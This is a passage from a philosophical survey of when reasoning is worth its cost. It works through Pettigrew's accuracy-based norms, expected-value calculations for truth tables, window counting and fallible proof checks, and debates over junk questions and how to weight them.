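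With Brier inaccuracy it is easy to see how large the improvement is. Suppose her credence in a sentence is p, and reasoning will change it to some q that she cannot yet predict. If she conditionalizes, the average of the possible values of q, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, equals p. Her expected inaccuracy is p(1 − p) now and will be q(1 − q) afterwards. The average of q(1 − q) is p minus the average of q², so the expected improvement is

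(average of q²) − p²,

which is the variance of q. The gain in accuracy that an agent expects from reasoning therefore depends entirely on how far she expects it to move her credence. Reasoning that is sure to leave her at p gains her nothing, and reasoning that is sure to settle the matter gains her the whole of p(1 − p).

Pettigrew explains why this is consistent with the earlier result that an agent cannot expect to become more accurate by adopting a different credence. Someone who decides to reason adopts a plan rather than a particular credence. The plan will give her different credences in different worlds, and tend to give her higher ones where the sentence is true.

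Accuracy and practical benefit are measured in different units, so an agent who cares about both needs an exchange rate between them. She can then compare the value of a deduction with that of an observation, or of a practical act such as making a sandwich. Pettigrew applies this to Friedman's example of a woman counting the windows of a building. The woman has counted 2,000 when she overhears that Madison Avenue runs from north-east to south-west. She already knows that Park Avenue is parallel to it, so she could stop and work out which way Park Avenue runs. Until she does, she has credence 1/4 in each of four directions. She also knows that the building has at most 10,000 windows, and has credence 1/8,000 in each total from 2,001 to 10,000.

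Counting and deduction each settle which of several possibilities is true, so she can work out the expected value of each activity and choose the better one. Pettigrew proposes this norm to replace both ZIP and the evidence permission. It explains why she should normally keep counting, but stop if the person next to her starts describing the symptoms of a stroke.

If she cared only about accuracy, though, her priorities would be strange. Her expected Brier inaccuracy is 0.75 when summed over the four directions, and just under 1 when summed over the 8,000 totals. A deduction that takes a few seconds would therefore gain her about three quarters as much accuracy as all the counting she has left. The count is worth finishing only because of the window contract, or because of a judgment that the number of windows matters more than the direction of a street.

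### A truth table, row by row

Pettigrew illustrates the approach with Jonas, a philosophy student who has just learned truth tables. His teacher asks him whether p → (q → p) is a tautology, meaning a formula that is true whatever the truth values of p and q. The table has four rows, and each can be marked true or false, so there are sixteen ways to fill in the final column. Only one is logically possible, but Jonas has not ruled out any of them. Suppose he gives each a credence of 1/16.

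He knows the formula is a tautology only if all four rows are true, so he begins with credence 1/16 that it is a tautology. When the first row comes out true, he rules out the eight columns that begin with "false" and conditionalizes, which doubles his credence to 1/8. It doubles again with each further true row, as the second column of the table below shows.

| Rows checked, all true so far | Credence that it is a tautology | Expected inaccuracy at that point | Expected inaccuracy as forecast at the start |
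|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0.0586 | 0.0586 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 0.1094 | 0.0547 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.1875 | 0.0469 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.0313 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns give expected Brier inaccuracies. Jonas's own expected inaccuracy, p(1 − p), rises until he reaches the fourth row, because he moves from being fairly sure that the formula is not a tautology to having no idea. The last column gives his forecasts from before he began, when he could not count on the rows coming out true. He thought there was an even chance that the first row would be false, which would have settled the question and left him with no inaccuracy. So his forecast for the end of the first row was ½ × 0.1094 + ½ × 0 = 0.0547, slightly less than the 0.0586 he started with. The forecasts fall from each row to the next, as the theorem requires.

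The four rows lower expected inaccuracy by 1/256, 2/256, 4/256 and 8/256. Each reduction is twice the one before it, and the last makes up more than half of the total.

The table also shows how correct reasoning can mislead. If Jonas were checking a formula that is false only in the fourth row, his credence would still climb from 1/16 to 1/2 over the first three rows. His actual inaccuracy would rise from 0.004 to 0.25 without any mistake on his part, then drop to zero when he completed the table. An agent in the middle of a long calculation may also be getting less accurate without knowing it.

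The exact figures depend on Jonas treating all sixteen columns alike. A student who had noticed that teachers like to ask about tautologies would start with a higher credence that the formula is one, and the rows would be worth different amounts to him.

### When credences do not fix the weights

The formula needs a number for each world. Jonas has a credence in every possible final column, and so in every world that matters, but most agents have credences only in a few sentences. If an agent obeys the norm of personal possibility, her credences are a weighted average over her open worlds, so Pettigrew uses those weights as the numbers.

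Sometimes an agent's credences fix the weights completely. The agent described earlier, with credences 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4 in A, B and "A or B", has four worlds open to it. Its three credences, together with the requirement that the weights sum to 1, give four equations, and only one set of weights satisfies them. If the agent had not yet worked out that the third sentence was the disjunction of the other two, eight worlds would have been open and many sets of weights would have fitted its credences.

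Different weights on the possible results can make the same piece of reasoning more or less valuable. Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in A and 1/2 in B, and has never thought about how they are related. She can buy a bet for 6 units that pays 10 if A is true. Her expected loss is 1 unit, so she will decline. A short derivation would tell her whether A and B are both true. If they are, she will buy the bet and gain 4 units.

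| Weights that fit her credences | Chance that A and B are both true | Value of the derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Half on both true, half on both false | 1/2 | 2 |
| A quarter on each combination | 1/4 | 1 |
| Half on only A true, half on only B true | 0 | 0 |

Under Pettigrew's rule, an agent must reason if reasoning is best on every set of weights that fits her credences. This agent never has to do the derivation if doing it has any disutility, because it is worthless on the weights in the last row. If the disutility is more than 2 units, she must not do it. Between 0 and 2 units, the derivation is best on some weights but not others, so she is under no obligation.

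This rule is cautious, and it seems to excuse the people who have thought least from thinking more. Someone who has already worked out how her sentences are related has fewer open worlds, and so usually fewer sets of weights to satisfy. She is therefore more likely than someone who has never looked into it to have to reason further.

### Lazy reasoners and ideal ones

That is awkward, because the value of information theorem was supposed to answer the complaint that Hacking's theory is too easy on lazy reasoners. Pettigrew discusses the philosopher Julia Staffel's version of the complaint, which is about someone who doubts that it is either raining or not raining.

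Hacking and Pettigrew reply that truths like this one take little effort to work out and are useful all the time, so the expected gain from the reasoning far outweighs the effort. Jonas could have checked p → (q → p) in a minute or two, but he had no use for the answer until his teacher asked about it, so he was not irrational to leave it unchecked until then.

Pettigrew points out that the standard depends on how much time and effort the reasoning takes each person, so nobody needs to draw a line between blatant and subtle contradictions or decide how many steps of deduction an ordinary person can manage. Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper had objected that Hacking's theory fails to capture what people can infer with limited cognitive resources. Pettigrew accounts for those limits by considering the time and effort each inference takes.

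Staffel also raises the case of a reasoner who runs out of time. Suppose someone offers the window counter a bet on the direction of Park Avenue just after she hears about Madison Avenue, and she has to answer immediately. Staffel thinks the counter is in some way worse placed than someone who must bid for the contract halfway through the count, because the counter already has all the evidence she needs. Pettigrew disagrees. If she has a few seconds to make the deduction and doesn't use them, we can criticize her, and the theorem explains why. If she doesn't have those seconds, she is doing the best she can, and it makes no difference that the missing step was a deduction rather than an observation. This seems right for a bounded agent, because a lack of time can put a proof out of reach just as it can an observation.

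A more serious difficulty is that the expected gain depends on the agent's own credences, which personal possibility hardly constrains. Suppose the mathematician is 90 percent sure, for no good reason, that some distant digit of pi is a 7. For 5 units she can buy a bet that pays 10 if she is right. She expects to gain 4 units if she buys it now and 4.5 if she works out the digit first, so she won't pay 1 unit to work it out. An onlooker with the more sensible credence of 10 percent expects her to lose 4 units if she buys the bet now and to gain 0.5 if she works out the digit first, so the onlooker values the computation at 4.5 units to her.

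The mathematician obeys Pettigrew's norm but still makes a poor decision about what to think about, because she is too confident to see any point in checking. The cost inequality rules out neglecting reasoning that one expects to be worthwhile, but it doesn't rule out having unreasonable credences to begin with.

If logical reasoning takes an agent no time, effort or memory, then r is zero, and by the accuracy version of the theorem the agent should settle every logical question on which it is still unsure. The practical version alone would require it to settle only those that might change a decision. Gathering empirical evidence may still take such an agent time or effort. For example, it may have to send a probe to another planet to find out what is there. Pettigrew concludes that ideal agents must know all of logic but need not know every empirical fact. Declan Smithies had defended a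 similar asymmetry on quite different grounds.

The reasoning has to be instantaneous as well as free. Skyrms imagines a decision maker who can always get more free information and postpone the decision a little longer. If she takes every opportunity to learn, she never acts. The theorem compares choosing now with learning and then choosing, so applying it repeatedly does not justify a policy of never choosing.

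### Proof attempts with unforeseeable results

Jonas knows in advance what he can learn from a row of the truth table, since it will come out either true or false. In most reasoning, the possible results aren't known in advance. A mathematician looking for a proof has no list of the ideas that might occur to her. If she could write one and say how each idea would bear on the lemma, she would already have done much of the work. Without such a list, she has no E₁, …, Eₖ to put into the formula. Pettigrew deliberately leaves aside the question of how an agent comes to rule out a world, which philosophers call the input problem.

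Skyrms shows that the theorem does not need the list. His version covers an agent who just thinks about some subject and may or may not have a flash of insight. She does not have to foresee her thoughts, but she does have to trust the credences they will lead to, a condition Skyrms calls M. Roughly, her current credence in the lemma, on the supposition that she will end up with credence 0.9 in it, is 0.9. Ulysses fails the condition because he expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but doesn't take this as any reason to believe that they are.

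In the mathematician's case the argument goes as follows:

1. Let U(p) be the expected utility of her best act when her credence in the lemma is p. Building on the lemma is worth 20p − 10 and the detour is worth 5, so U(p) is the larger of these. Its graph is flat up to p = 0.75 and then slopes upward. Like any function obtained by taking the highest of several straight lines, it is convex, meaning that it never bends downward.
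2. By condition M, her present credence of 0.8 is the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.
3. For a convex function, the average of the values is never less than the value at the average. So the expected value of U after she has thought is at least U(0.8), which is 6.

This proves that she doesn't expect free thinking to harm her, but to apply the cost inequality she also has to know how much it will help. Condition M doesn't determine this. If she is sure that an hour's thought will leave her credence at 0.8, her expected gain is zero. If she thinks it will move her credence to 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability, her expected gain is 0.5 units, because at 0.7 she would switch to the detour. If she is sure it will settle the lemma, her expected gain is 3 units. All three forecasts satisfy the condition because each averages to 0.8.

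A rough forecast can still help her. Suppose that, based on her experience with similar lemmas, she thinks she has a 1 in 4 chance of finding a proof within the hour and no real chance of finding a counterexample. "I find a proof" and "I don't" form a partition, even if she has no idea what the proof would look like. If she fails, her credence in the lemma should fall to (0.8 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.73, which is below 0.75, so she would take the detour. Her expected utility if she spends the hour is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25, a gain of 0.25. Much of this gain comes from what she would learn by failing.

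The mathematician may learn more from an hour's work than whether she found a proof. She might find a special case, or a reason to think that the lemma is false. Pettigrew notes that Hosiasson proved more generally that more detailed information never has a lower expected value than less detailed information. So the hour is worth at least 0.25 units, provided that the mathematician trusts the rest of her thinking too, and at most the 3 units she would gain from certainty. If she loses less than 0.25 units by giving up the hour, she should work on the lemma, and if she loses more than 3, she shouldn't. If the loss is in between, she needs a better forecast, which also takes time to make.

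An agent can therefore apply the norm without foreseeing what she will learn from a proof attempt, as long as she can estimate how likely it is to succeed. But the norm handles the value of new ideas badly. While working on the lemma, the mathematician might think of a definition that helps her with quite different problems. She cannot now have a credence in a sentence about something she has not yet conceived of, and condition M applies only to sentences in which she already has credences. Ruling out worlds directly, as Pettigrew's framework allows, does not help either, because each world assigns truth values only to sentences she already considers. The best she can do is add a rough allowance for surprises, based on how often such hours have led to ideas she later used.

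## What makes one logical question worth more than another

If reasoning uses no time or other resources, an agent that trusts its own future credences never expects it to do harm, and expects it to be worthwhile if there is any chance that it will change those credences. For a bounded agent, reasoning about nearly any logical question has some chance of doing so. The value of information theorem therefore favors thinking about almost all of them, but the mathematician with one hour still needs a way to rank them.

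Disjunctions are a good test for any proposed ranking. The mathematician knows that 101 is a sum of two squares, so she can infer that either 101 is a sum of two squares or the first digit of pi is a 7. She can then do the same with the second digit, the third and so on. Suppose she has credence 0.9 in each of these disjunctions until she thinks about it, as Hacking's theory allows, and needs five seconds to settle each one. Settling one lowers her expected Brier inaccuracy by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so an hour of this lowers it by 720 × 0.09 = 64.8. Settling the lemma would lower it by only 0.16. If accuracy about every sentence counts equally, she should spend all her working time on such disjunctions and none on the lemma.

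### Decisions to come

One way to avoid this result is to value a question only for its bearing on decisions. On this view, the mathematician's disjunctions are worth nothing to her, because nobody will offer her a bet on them.

A question can be worth more in this sense than another whose answer is more uncertain, as an example in *Good Questions* (Pérez Carballo 2018) shows. A player has to predict how two coins landed. The first coin was fair, and the second had a 70 percent chance of landing heads. A correct prediction pays $15 for two tails, $10 for tails then heads, $5 for heads then tails, and nothing for two heads. The best prediction is tails then heads, with an expected payoff of $3.50. Before choosing, the player may ask an oracle how one of the coins landed.

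- If the first coin landed heads, the player would switch to heads then tails and expect $1.50 instead of nothing. If it landed tails, the player would not switch. The question is worth 0.5 × $1.50 = $0.75.
- If the second coin landed tails, the player would switch to two tails and expect $7.50 instead of nothing. If it landed heads, the player would not switch. The question is worth 0.3 × $7.50 = $2.25.

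So the player should ask about the second coin, even though they are more certain how it landed. The calculation would be the same for two unproved lemmas.

A question's worth in this sense can also change when the reasoner has a new decision to make. Friedman describes walking along a waterfront, wondering what the "S.S." in the names of boats stands for, and walking on without finding out. A week later she wins a boat in a contest and has to name it, so she looks up the answer. It stands for "steam screw", which doesn't describe her boat, a canoe.

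But most theorems don't bear on any decision that the people proving them can foresee. Number theorists studied the factors of whole numbers for centuries before anyone used them to encrypt messages. If a question's value depends only on foreseeable decisions, most of their work was worth no more than the disjunctions.

### Clutter and junk

A looser test is whether the answer would serve any interest. The philosopher Gilbert Harman wrote in 1986 that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) explains that Harman was arguing against the view that people ought to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Memory and attention are limited, and most of those consequences are useless.

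Friedman's 2018 paper *Junk Beliefs and Interest-Driven Epistemology* turns this advice into a strict principle. A subject is junk for a person at a given time if having beliefs about it would serve none of that person's interests, and nobody may have beliefs about a subject that is junk for them. Friedman concludes that evidence alone cannot even permit a belief. Either the genuine norms of belief already take interests into account, or interests regularly override them.

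The principle rules out the disjunctions, but Balcerak Jackson and colleagues think it forbids too much. Suppose you have good evidence that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbor will take an umbrella to work. While walking the dog, you wonder whether he will take one. You don't care, but surely you may conclude that he will. Friedman could reply that wondering about something is a way of being interested in it. But then nothing a person wonders about is junk, and practical interests no longer restrict what anyone may believe.

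Their own proposal moves the norm from believing to asking. A reasoner ought not to ask or consider junk questions, but once a question has come up, she may give the answer her evidence supports. The "ought" is mild, and they compare violating it to conduct that would get a professional inquirer a poor performance review but not dismissal. The mathematician therefore ought not to start on her list of disjunctions, but if a colleague reads one out, she may agree that it is true. Like Haziza's conditional permission, this suits deduction, where most of the effort goes into considering the question.

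Even so, the norm only separates questions worth asking from those that aren't. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues intend it to cover discernment, which is asking questions worth asking, but not timeliness, which is asking them at the right moment. The norm may exclude the digit of pi, but if the lemma and the program both serve some interest, it gives the mathematician no reason to start with one rather than the other.

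The reasoner may also be unable to tell which questions are junk. Whether an answer would serve her interests depends on what follows from it, and she hasn't worked that out. An equation that looks irrelevant may turn out to be equivalent to the lemma she is trying to prove. A logically omniscient agent would not face this problem, because it would have no open logical questions.

### Accuracy and its pursuit

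Pérez Carballo tries to rank questions without appealing to practical interests. A question's worth is still the expected gain from learning its answer, but that gain is measured in accuracy.

Good measures of accuracy sometimes disagree about which question is worth more. In Pérez Carballo's example, a coin is either fair or has an 80 percent chance of landing tails, and somebody is about to toss it three times. You can find out either whether it is biased or how the first toss will land, and each answer tells you something about the other. Suppose your credence that it is biased is 0.3. If you measure Brier inaccuracy over the sixteen possible combinations of bias and tosses, the question about bias is worth 0.092 and the question about the toss 0.086. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of your credence in the combination that turns out to be true, reverses the order, giving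 0.611 for the bias and 0.677 for the toss. Both measures are strictly proper, so we can't choose between them by requiring strict propriety. Pérez Carballo tried 45 combinations of bias and credence, and the two measures ranked the questions differently in 10.

*Interventions in inquiry* (Carr, 2025) raises a more basic objection to treating accuracy as the goal of inquiry. Suppose a biologist finds an isolated ecosystem of plants and fungi that will change unpredictably. She can observe it and remain unsure about much of its future, or she can burn it to ash, which will predictably stay ash. Burning it would make her beliefs about it more accurate, but no norm of inquiry requires her to do that. Similarly, someone who wants to know how likely the next ball from an urn is to be blue need not pour in blue dye. Carr concludes that inquiry aims to discover truths, not to create them, although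 either can make beliefs more accurate.

Carr explores, without endorsing, the view that accuracy about a claim is valuable for inquiry only if nothing the inquirer could do would change the claim's chance of being true. Claims of pure mathematics meet this condition, because nobody can change whether a lemma is true. A claim about what the mathematician's computer will print at noon does not, because she could replace the program with one that prints a zero. But the disjunctions about 101 also meet the condition, since she can only discover that they are true, so it gives her no reason to ignore them. Carr presents the condition as necessary but probably not sufficient.

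It is nevertheless useful to distinguish valuing accurate belief from valuing the pursuit of it. Carr points out that it is irrational to believe a contradiction about the number of blades of grass on a lawn, even if nobody has any reason to count them. Standards for belief apply however trivial the subject, while standards for inquiry have to be selective. Accuracy alone cannot determine which questions to pursue. A note in an earlier draft of Carr's paper, *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief*, explains that claims left off an inquirer's agenda are also true or false, so accuracy by itself does not justify ignoring them.

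### Fruitfulness and explanation

Perhaps the lemma is worth more than the digit because its answer would help with other questions. Suppose the mathematician has credence 0.8 in the lemma, and her credence in some theorem is 0.9 if the lemma holds and 0.3 if it doesn't. Settling the lemma would then lower her expected inaccuracy about the theorem by 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.0576. With ten such theorems, the lemma is worth 0.16 + 0.576 = 0.736. The digit has no bearing on any of them, so it is worth only 0.25.

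This reason to prefer the lemma is not purely epistemic, because it depends on which other questions she counts. Take any unrelated claim X in which she has credence 0.5. Settling the digit would lower her expected inaccuracy about "the digit is odd or X" by 0.0625, and settling the lemma would lower it by 0.04 for "the lemma holds or X". If she adds both disjunctions for each of 22 such claims, settling the digit again gives the larger total reduction, 1.625 against 1.616. Every claim is fruitful for the endless disjunctions that contain it, so fruitfulness gives a sensible ranking only if she already has a list of other questions that matter.

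Pérez Carballo suggests giving more weight to accuracy about a claim the more that claim would contribute to a good explanation. Suppose a coin has landed heads four times out of five. You are about 70 percent sure that it is biased toward heads and, independently, 70 percent sure that it is five days old. Accuracy alone gives you no reason to prefer investigating one over the other, but only the bias would help to explain the tosses, so accuracy about the bias counts for more.

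Pérez Carballo roughly measures that contribution by how stable the claim would make the fact to be explained. Suppose the pile of student essays on your desk turns out to consist entirely of copies of a colleague's paper. One possible explanation is that several people happened to print the paper just before you collected your essays, in which case a delay of a few seconds would have changed the pile. Another is that your colleague had the custodian open your office and swapped the essays for copies. The second explanation is better because the copies would have been there even if many small details had been different.

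It is hard to see how to apply this measure to mathematics. On the usual account of counterfactuals, a theorem would still have been true whatever else had been different, so every lemma and every disjunction gets the maximum stability score. Pérez Carballo also defines a version that uses the agent's own credences about what would have happened, and a mathematician who isn't omniscient could have suitable ones. But she would need views about what arithmetic would have been like if part of it had been false. Pérez Carballo's general approach doesn't depend on stability, so a better theory of mathematical explanation could replace stability.

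Pérez Carballo also considers the objection that the weights are ad hoc, since the coin's age would deserve more weight if we wanted to explain why the coin was shiny. Pérez Carballo replies by making the weights relative to what we want to explain. That seems reasonable, though someone still has to choose what to explain.

### The window counter's sums

Pettigrew's window counter considers four street directions equally likely and 8,000 totals equally likely. Her case shows how much the choice of measure and weights can matter. The table gives the expected inaccuracy she would remove by settling each question.

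| Measure | Direction of the street | Number of windows |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, averaged over the answers | 0.1875 | 0.000125 |
| Brier, summed over the answers | 0.75 | 0.999875 |
| Logarithmic | 2 bits | About 13 bits |
| Brier, summed over every disjunction of the answers | 3 | About 2⁷⁹⁹⁸ |

With n equally likely answers, the Brier sum is 1 − 1/n. This is always below 1, so it is nearly the same for thousands of possibilities as for millions. The logarithmic measure is log₂ n, which goes up by one bit each time the number of possibilities doubles. The last row counts sentences such as "there are 2,001 or 2,002 windows", and its second figure has more than 2,400 digits. All four are reasonable ways to measure accuracy, but the street is worth 1,500 times as much as the windows in the first row and almost nothing compared with them in the last.

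The two measures also differ on rough answers. A glazier could probably prepare her bid from a count accurate to within ten windows. That would leave 21 possible totals, so she would gain about 8.6 of the 13 bits, but her Brier sum would fall by less than 0.05. The measures differ in the same way when a mathematician narrows an unknown whole number to a small range.

Whether the window counter should stop also depends on how stopping would affect the count. If working out the direction would delay the count by five seconds and do no other harm, she can get both answers, and on every measure she should stop. If it would certainly ruin the count for good, she can get only one, and she should prefer to keep counting, narrowly on the summed Brier measure and clearly on the logarithmic measure.

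Now suppose stopping has a 50% chance of ruining the count. On the Brier measure she would gain 0.75 and expect to lose 0.5, so she should stop. But on the logarithmic measure she would gain 2 bits and expect to lose 6.5, so she should carry on.

Weighting the questions by how much they matter to her can reverse the result on either measure. If the number of windows matters twice as much to her as the direction of the street, her expected loss on the Brier measure rises to 1.0 and she should keep counting. On the logarithmic measure, she should stop counting if the direction matters more than 3.2 times as much as the number of windows.

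### Pettigrew's replacement for ZIP

Pettigrew argues that ZIP and the norms it conflicts with are all false as general rules. The window counter has excellent evidence about Park Avenue, but in the original case she is neither required nor permitted to stop and draw the conclusion it supports. This counts against both the evidence permission and the stronger norm that people ought to judge whatever their evidence supports. ZIP fails too, because she ought to abandon the count if the person beside her describes the symptoms of a stroke.

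Pettigrew replaces them all with the single norm of maximizing expected value, whether practical, epistemic or both. This removes the conflict Friedman describes, in which one norm permits what another forbids, because only one norm remains. It also explains why the old norms seemed plausible. Drawing an obvious conclusion usually takes so little effort that it does no harm, and a question that someone is already trying to answer is usually worth more than whatever might interrupt it.

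Pettigrew applies the norm to attention in general, including shifts of attention that nobody consciously chooses. It can also apply to habits. Each disjunction takes the mathematician only five seconds, but a habit of stopping for them could keep her from getting to the lemma.

The results may be different for groups. Pettigrew describes people who each attend to one narrow feature of a situation. Each may end up worse informed than if they had looked around more evenly, but their combined evidence is richer because it overlaps less. A mathematician might therefore choose one question if she cares about her own accuracy and another if she cares about her department's.

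An obvious objection is that anyone can now justify finishing the count, working out the direction of the street or going through the disjunctions one by one by choosing suitable weights, so the weighted view gives less definite advice than ZIP did.

The best reply is that the norm restricts patterns of choice even when it permits either option in a single choice. Suppose the window counter stops to work out one street's direction, at a 50% risk of ruining her count. Later she refuses to stop for an equally interesting and equally uncertain street, though the risk is only 25%. On the Brier measure, the first choice makes sense only if the number of windows matters less than 1.5 times as much as a street, and the second only if it matters more than 3 times as much. If nothing else has changed, no set of weights justifies both choices, so we can criticize her without first deciding how much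 the number of windows matters.

Many of the weights aren't free choices either. Once the mathematician decides that her longer proof matters, her credences determine how much the lemma is worth as a step toward it. This only partly answers the objection, because she still can't use the norm to decide which final questions matter.

### Whether the weights can be purely epistemic

Nobody could derive those final weights from accuracy alone, because counting a lemma for more than a disjunction violates a standard assumption about pure accuracy measures. Under this assumption, which Carr discusses and which is called extensionality, the value of a set of credences depends only on the numbers and on which claims are true, not on what the claims are about or how useful they are.

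Explanation is a better candidate for a purely epistemic source of weights, because people can want to understand something without wanting to use it. If the lemma would show why several theorems hold, the mathematician has a reason to prefer it to the disjunctions. But the value of explanation doesn't determine whether she should spend her time explaining facts about prime numbers or facts about knots.

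*Perspectives, Questions, and Epistemic Value* (2020), by Khalifa and Millson, accepts that a question's worth has to depend on something about the inquirer. On their view, only true answers to relevant questions have fundamental epistemic value, and relevance depends on the inquirer's interests, social role and background assumptions, so what they call epistemic value varies with a person's job.

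It may not matter much whether the weights are purely epistemic, provided that they don't distort what people believe. Pérez Carballo shows that the weighted Brier measure remains strictly proper if every claim has a fixed, positive weight. An agent with credence 0.7 in the lemma therefore expects 0.7 to be the most accurate credence to have, whether the lemma has a weight of 1 or 1,000. Practical interests can affect which question she works on without giving her any reason to be more confident of a particular answer.

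The result does not cover a weight of zero. If accuracy about a claim counted for nothing, any credence in it would be as good as any other, even one that contradicted the mathematician's other credences. She can reasonably ignore her disjunctions when deciding how to spend the hour, but if she forms credences in them, the ordinary standards of accuracy still apply.

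## When more reasoning does not improve expected accuracy

It is tempting to conclude from the value of information theorem that the longer the mathematician thinks, the more accurate she will become. That could mean any of three things:

- Further reasoning will in fact make her credences more accurate.
- By her present credences, she should expect further reasoning to make them more accurate.
- She should expect a gain in accuracy that is worth more than the time and effort the reasoning takes.

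Correct reasoning can lower someone's actual accuracy, as it did for Jonas while he worked through the first three rows of a truth table whose last row was false. Pettigrew gives a simpler example, in which someone has credence 0.1 that it is sunny, 0.4 that it is windy and 0.5 that it is raining, and it is actually sunny. She learns that it isn't raining, so her credences in sun and wind rise to 0.2 and 0.8. Her credence in the truth has doubled, but her Brier inaccuracy, summed over the three possibilities, has risen from 1.22 to 1.28 because she is now far too sure that it is windy. The same could happen to someone who rules out one of the three possible remainders when dividing a large number by 3.

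As Pettigrew points out, an inquirer who cares only about accuracy could nearly always gather further evidence that she would expect to help, since she is rarely certain of the answer. So her reasons to stop usually come from the time and effort it would take. Whether the gain is worth it depends on what else she could be doing.

The theorem supports only the claim about expected accuracy, and it applies only to a reasoner who learns nothing false, whose possible results don't overlap, and who conditionalizes on the result. People reasoning in their heads under time pressure often don't meet these conditions.

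### A method that makes mistakes

A calculation with 110 steps and a 1 in 500 chance of a slip at each step has about a 20 percent chance of containing at least one slip. Suppose a mathematician remembers proving a lemma years ago and now has credence 0.9 in it. She can check it by a method that gives the wrong verdict 20 percent of the time, whether the lemma is true or false. Her current expected Brier inaccuracy is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

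If she treats the verdict as certain, she will end up with credence 1 or 0, and 20 percent of the time she will be as wrong as possible. Her expected inaccuracy rises to 0.20. If she treats the verdict as evidence and conditionalizes on it, the possibilities are these:

| Verdict | Chance that the lemma is true and she gets this verdict | Chance that it is false and she gets this verdict | Her credence in the lemma afterwards |
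|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.973 |
| "False" | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.692 |

Her expected inaccuracy is now 0.74 × 0.973 × 0.027 + 0.26 × 0.692 × 0.308, or about 0.075, so the check improves her expected accuracy. After an unfavorable verdict she should still think the lemma is probably true, because that verdict is more than twice as likely to come from a mistake in the check as from a false lemma.

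More generally, someone who treats the verdict of a method with error rate e as certain has an expected inaccuracy of e. If her credence was p, she gains only if e is less than p(1 − p). This threshold shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so naive trust in a fallible method does the most harm to someone who already had good reason to be confident. If her credence in a lemma is 0.9, the method must err less than 9 percent of the time. If her credence is 0.5, it need only err less than 25 percent of the time, so even naive trust in a method that errs 20 percent of the time would lower her expected inaccuracy from 0.25 to 0.20.

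She can also go wrong by trusting the method somewhat too much. If she thinks it errs 5 percent of the time, she expects the check to lower her inaccuracy to about 0.036. An onlooker who knows the true error rate, and otherwise agrees with her, expects the check to raise it to 0.111. The theorem still holds for her own expectations, but they rest on a false belief about the method.

Checking again does not always improve accuracy. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone pulls on a door to check that it is locked, then pulls again a minute later. The second pull can hardly change her mind, because its result was almost certain to match the first. The mathematician's second check is likewise uninformative if it repeats any slip she made in the first, but if the errors are independent, it lowers her expected inaccuracy from 0.075 to 0.056. So she would do better to look for a different proof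 than to reread the old one.

The harm to her accuracy need not affect what she does. Suppose she faces the same choice as in her longer proof, where building on the lemma was worth 10 units if it was true and −10 if it was false, and the detour was worth 5. Without the check, she would build on the lemma and expect 8 units. With the check, she expects 8.3 whether she treats the verdict as certain or as evidence, because either way she builds on the lemma if the verdict is "true" and takes the detour if it is "false". Her misplaced certainty would matter if somebody offered her a bet at long odds.

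### Certainty about a falsehood

When the mathematician conditionalizes on the fact that she got a certain verdict, she learns something true, and the theorem applies. The problem arises when she instead takes herself to have learned that the lemma is false and rules out every world in which it is true. Hacking's theory needs an account of when reasoning entitles her to do that. Pettigrew mentions, but does not rely on, the option that a reasoner rules out a world if she excludes it by a reliable process, meaning one that tends not to exclude the actual world. A method that is right 80 percent of the time might well count as reliable in this sense, but in the example she would do better not to rule out any worlds on its verdict alone unless she started out quite unsure.

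Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, argue that a person who becomes certain of something false should still conditionalize on it. The usual betting argument does not establish this. In their example, an agent has credence 0.8 in E and 0.4 in "X and E". Conditionalizing on E would give X a credence of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, but the agent plans to give it 0.4. A bookmaker can offer her three bets, the last after she becomes certain of E, on which she loses a total of 0.08 if E is true. But if E and X are both false, she gains 0.32. Michael Rescorla fixed this by having the bookmaker cancel the last bet if E is false, so that the agent loses money either way. Staffel and De Bona give an argument of this stronger kind for personally possible worlds, where the falsehood may be a logical one.

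The result is easier to accept when the error is a subtle one in a long proof than when it is blatant. Suppose Jonas is filling in the truth table for p → (q → p) and carelessly writes "false" in the second row. If he conditionalizes on this, he becomes certain that a simple tautology isn't one, without breaking any rule. Staffel thinks this verdict is wrong. Pettigrew replies that Jonas responds correctly to his new certainty, and that his mistake was becoming certain. The mistake is like a brief malfunction of the eyes that makes someone certain that a green hat is yellow.

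That diagnosis seems right, but the mistake is harder to correct than the comparison suggests. Once Jonas has ruled out a world, conditionalizing never raises his credence in it above 0. He also expects no gain in accuracy from checking the row again, because at credence 0 his expected inaccuracy is 0. A reasoner who knows that she makes slips should therefore seldom rule anything out on the basis of a single calculation. She can give some credence to worlds in which she has made a slip, though she then needs a credence about how often she makes them.

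It can still be reasonable to risk becoming certain of a falsehood. Pettigrew describes an investigator who equally suspects a company's chief executive, finance chief and operations chief of fraud. The chief executive's loyal assistant knows who did it. If it was the finance chief or the operations chief, the assistant will name that person. If it was the chief executive, the assistant will say that it was one of the other two. If the investigator believes whatever the assistant says, her expected Brier inaccuracy, summed over the suspects, falls from 0.67 to 0.5, because the chance of learning exactly who did it outweighs the chance of being deceived. Under a logarithmic measure, she should never ask, because having credence 0 in the truth carries an infinite penalty, and even a small chance of that more than offsets any possible gain.

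### The unmarked clock and the headscarf

Evidence can also mislead when everything the reasoner learns is true. The philosopher Timothy Williamson imagined a clock with one hand and no numerals. You know that the hand points exactly at one of the twelve hours, and you give each a credence of 1/12. You can see where it points to within an hour either side. So if the hand is at 2, you learn that it is at 1, 2 or 3, and if it is at 3, you learn that it is at 2, 3 or 4. These possible pieces of evidence overlap, and you can't tell which one you have. If you could tell that your evidence was "1, 2 or 3", you could infer that the hand was at 2.

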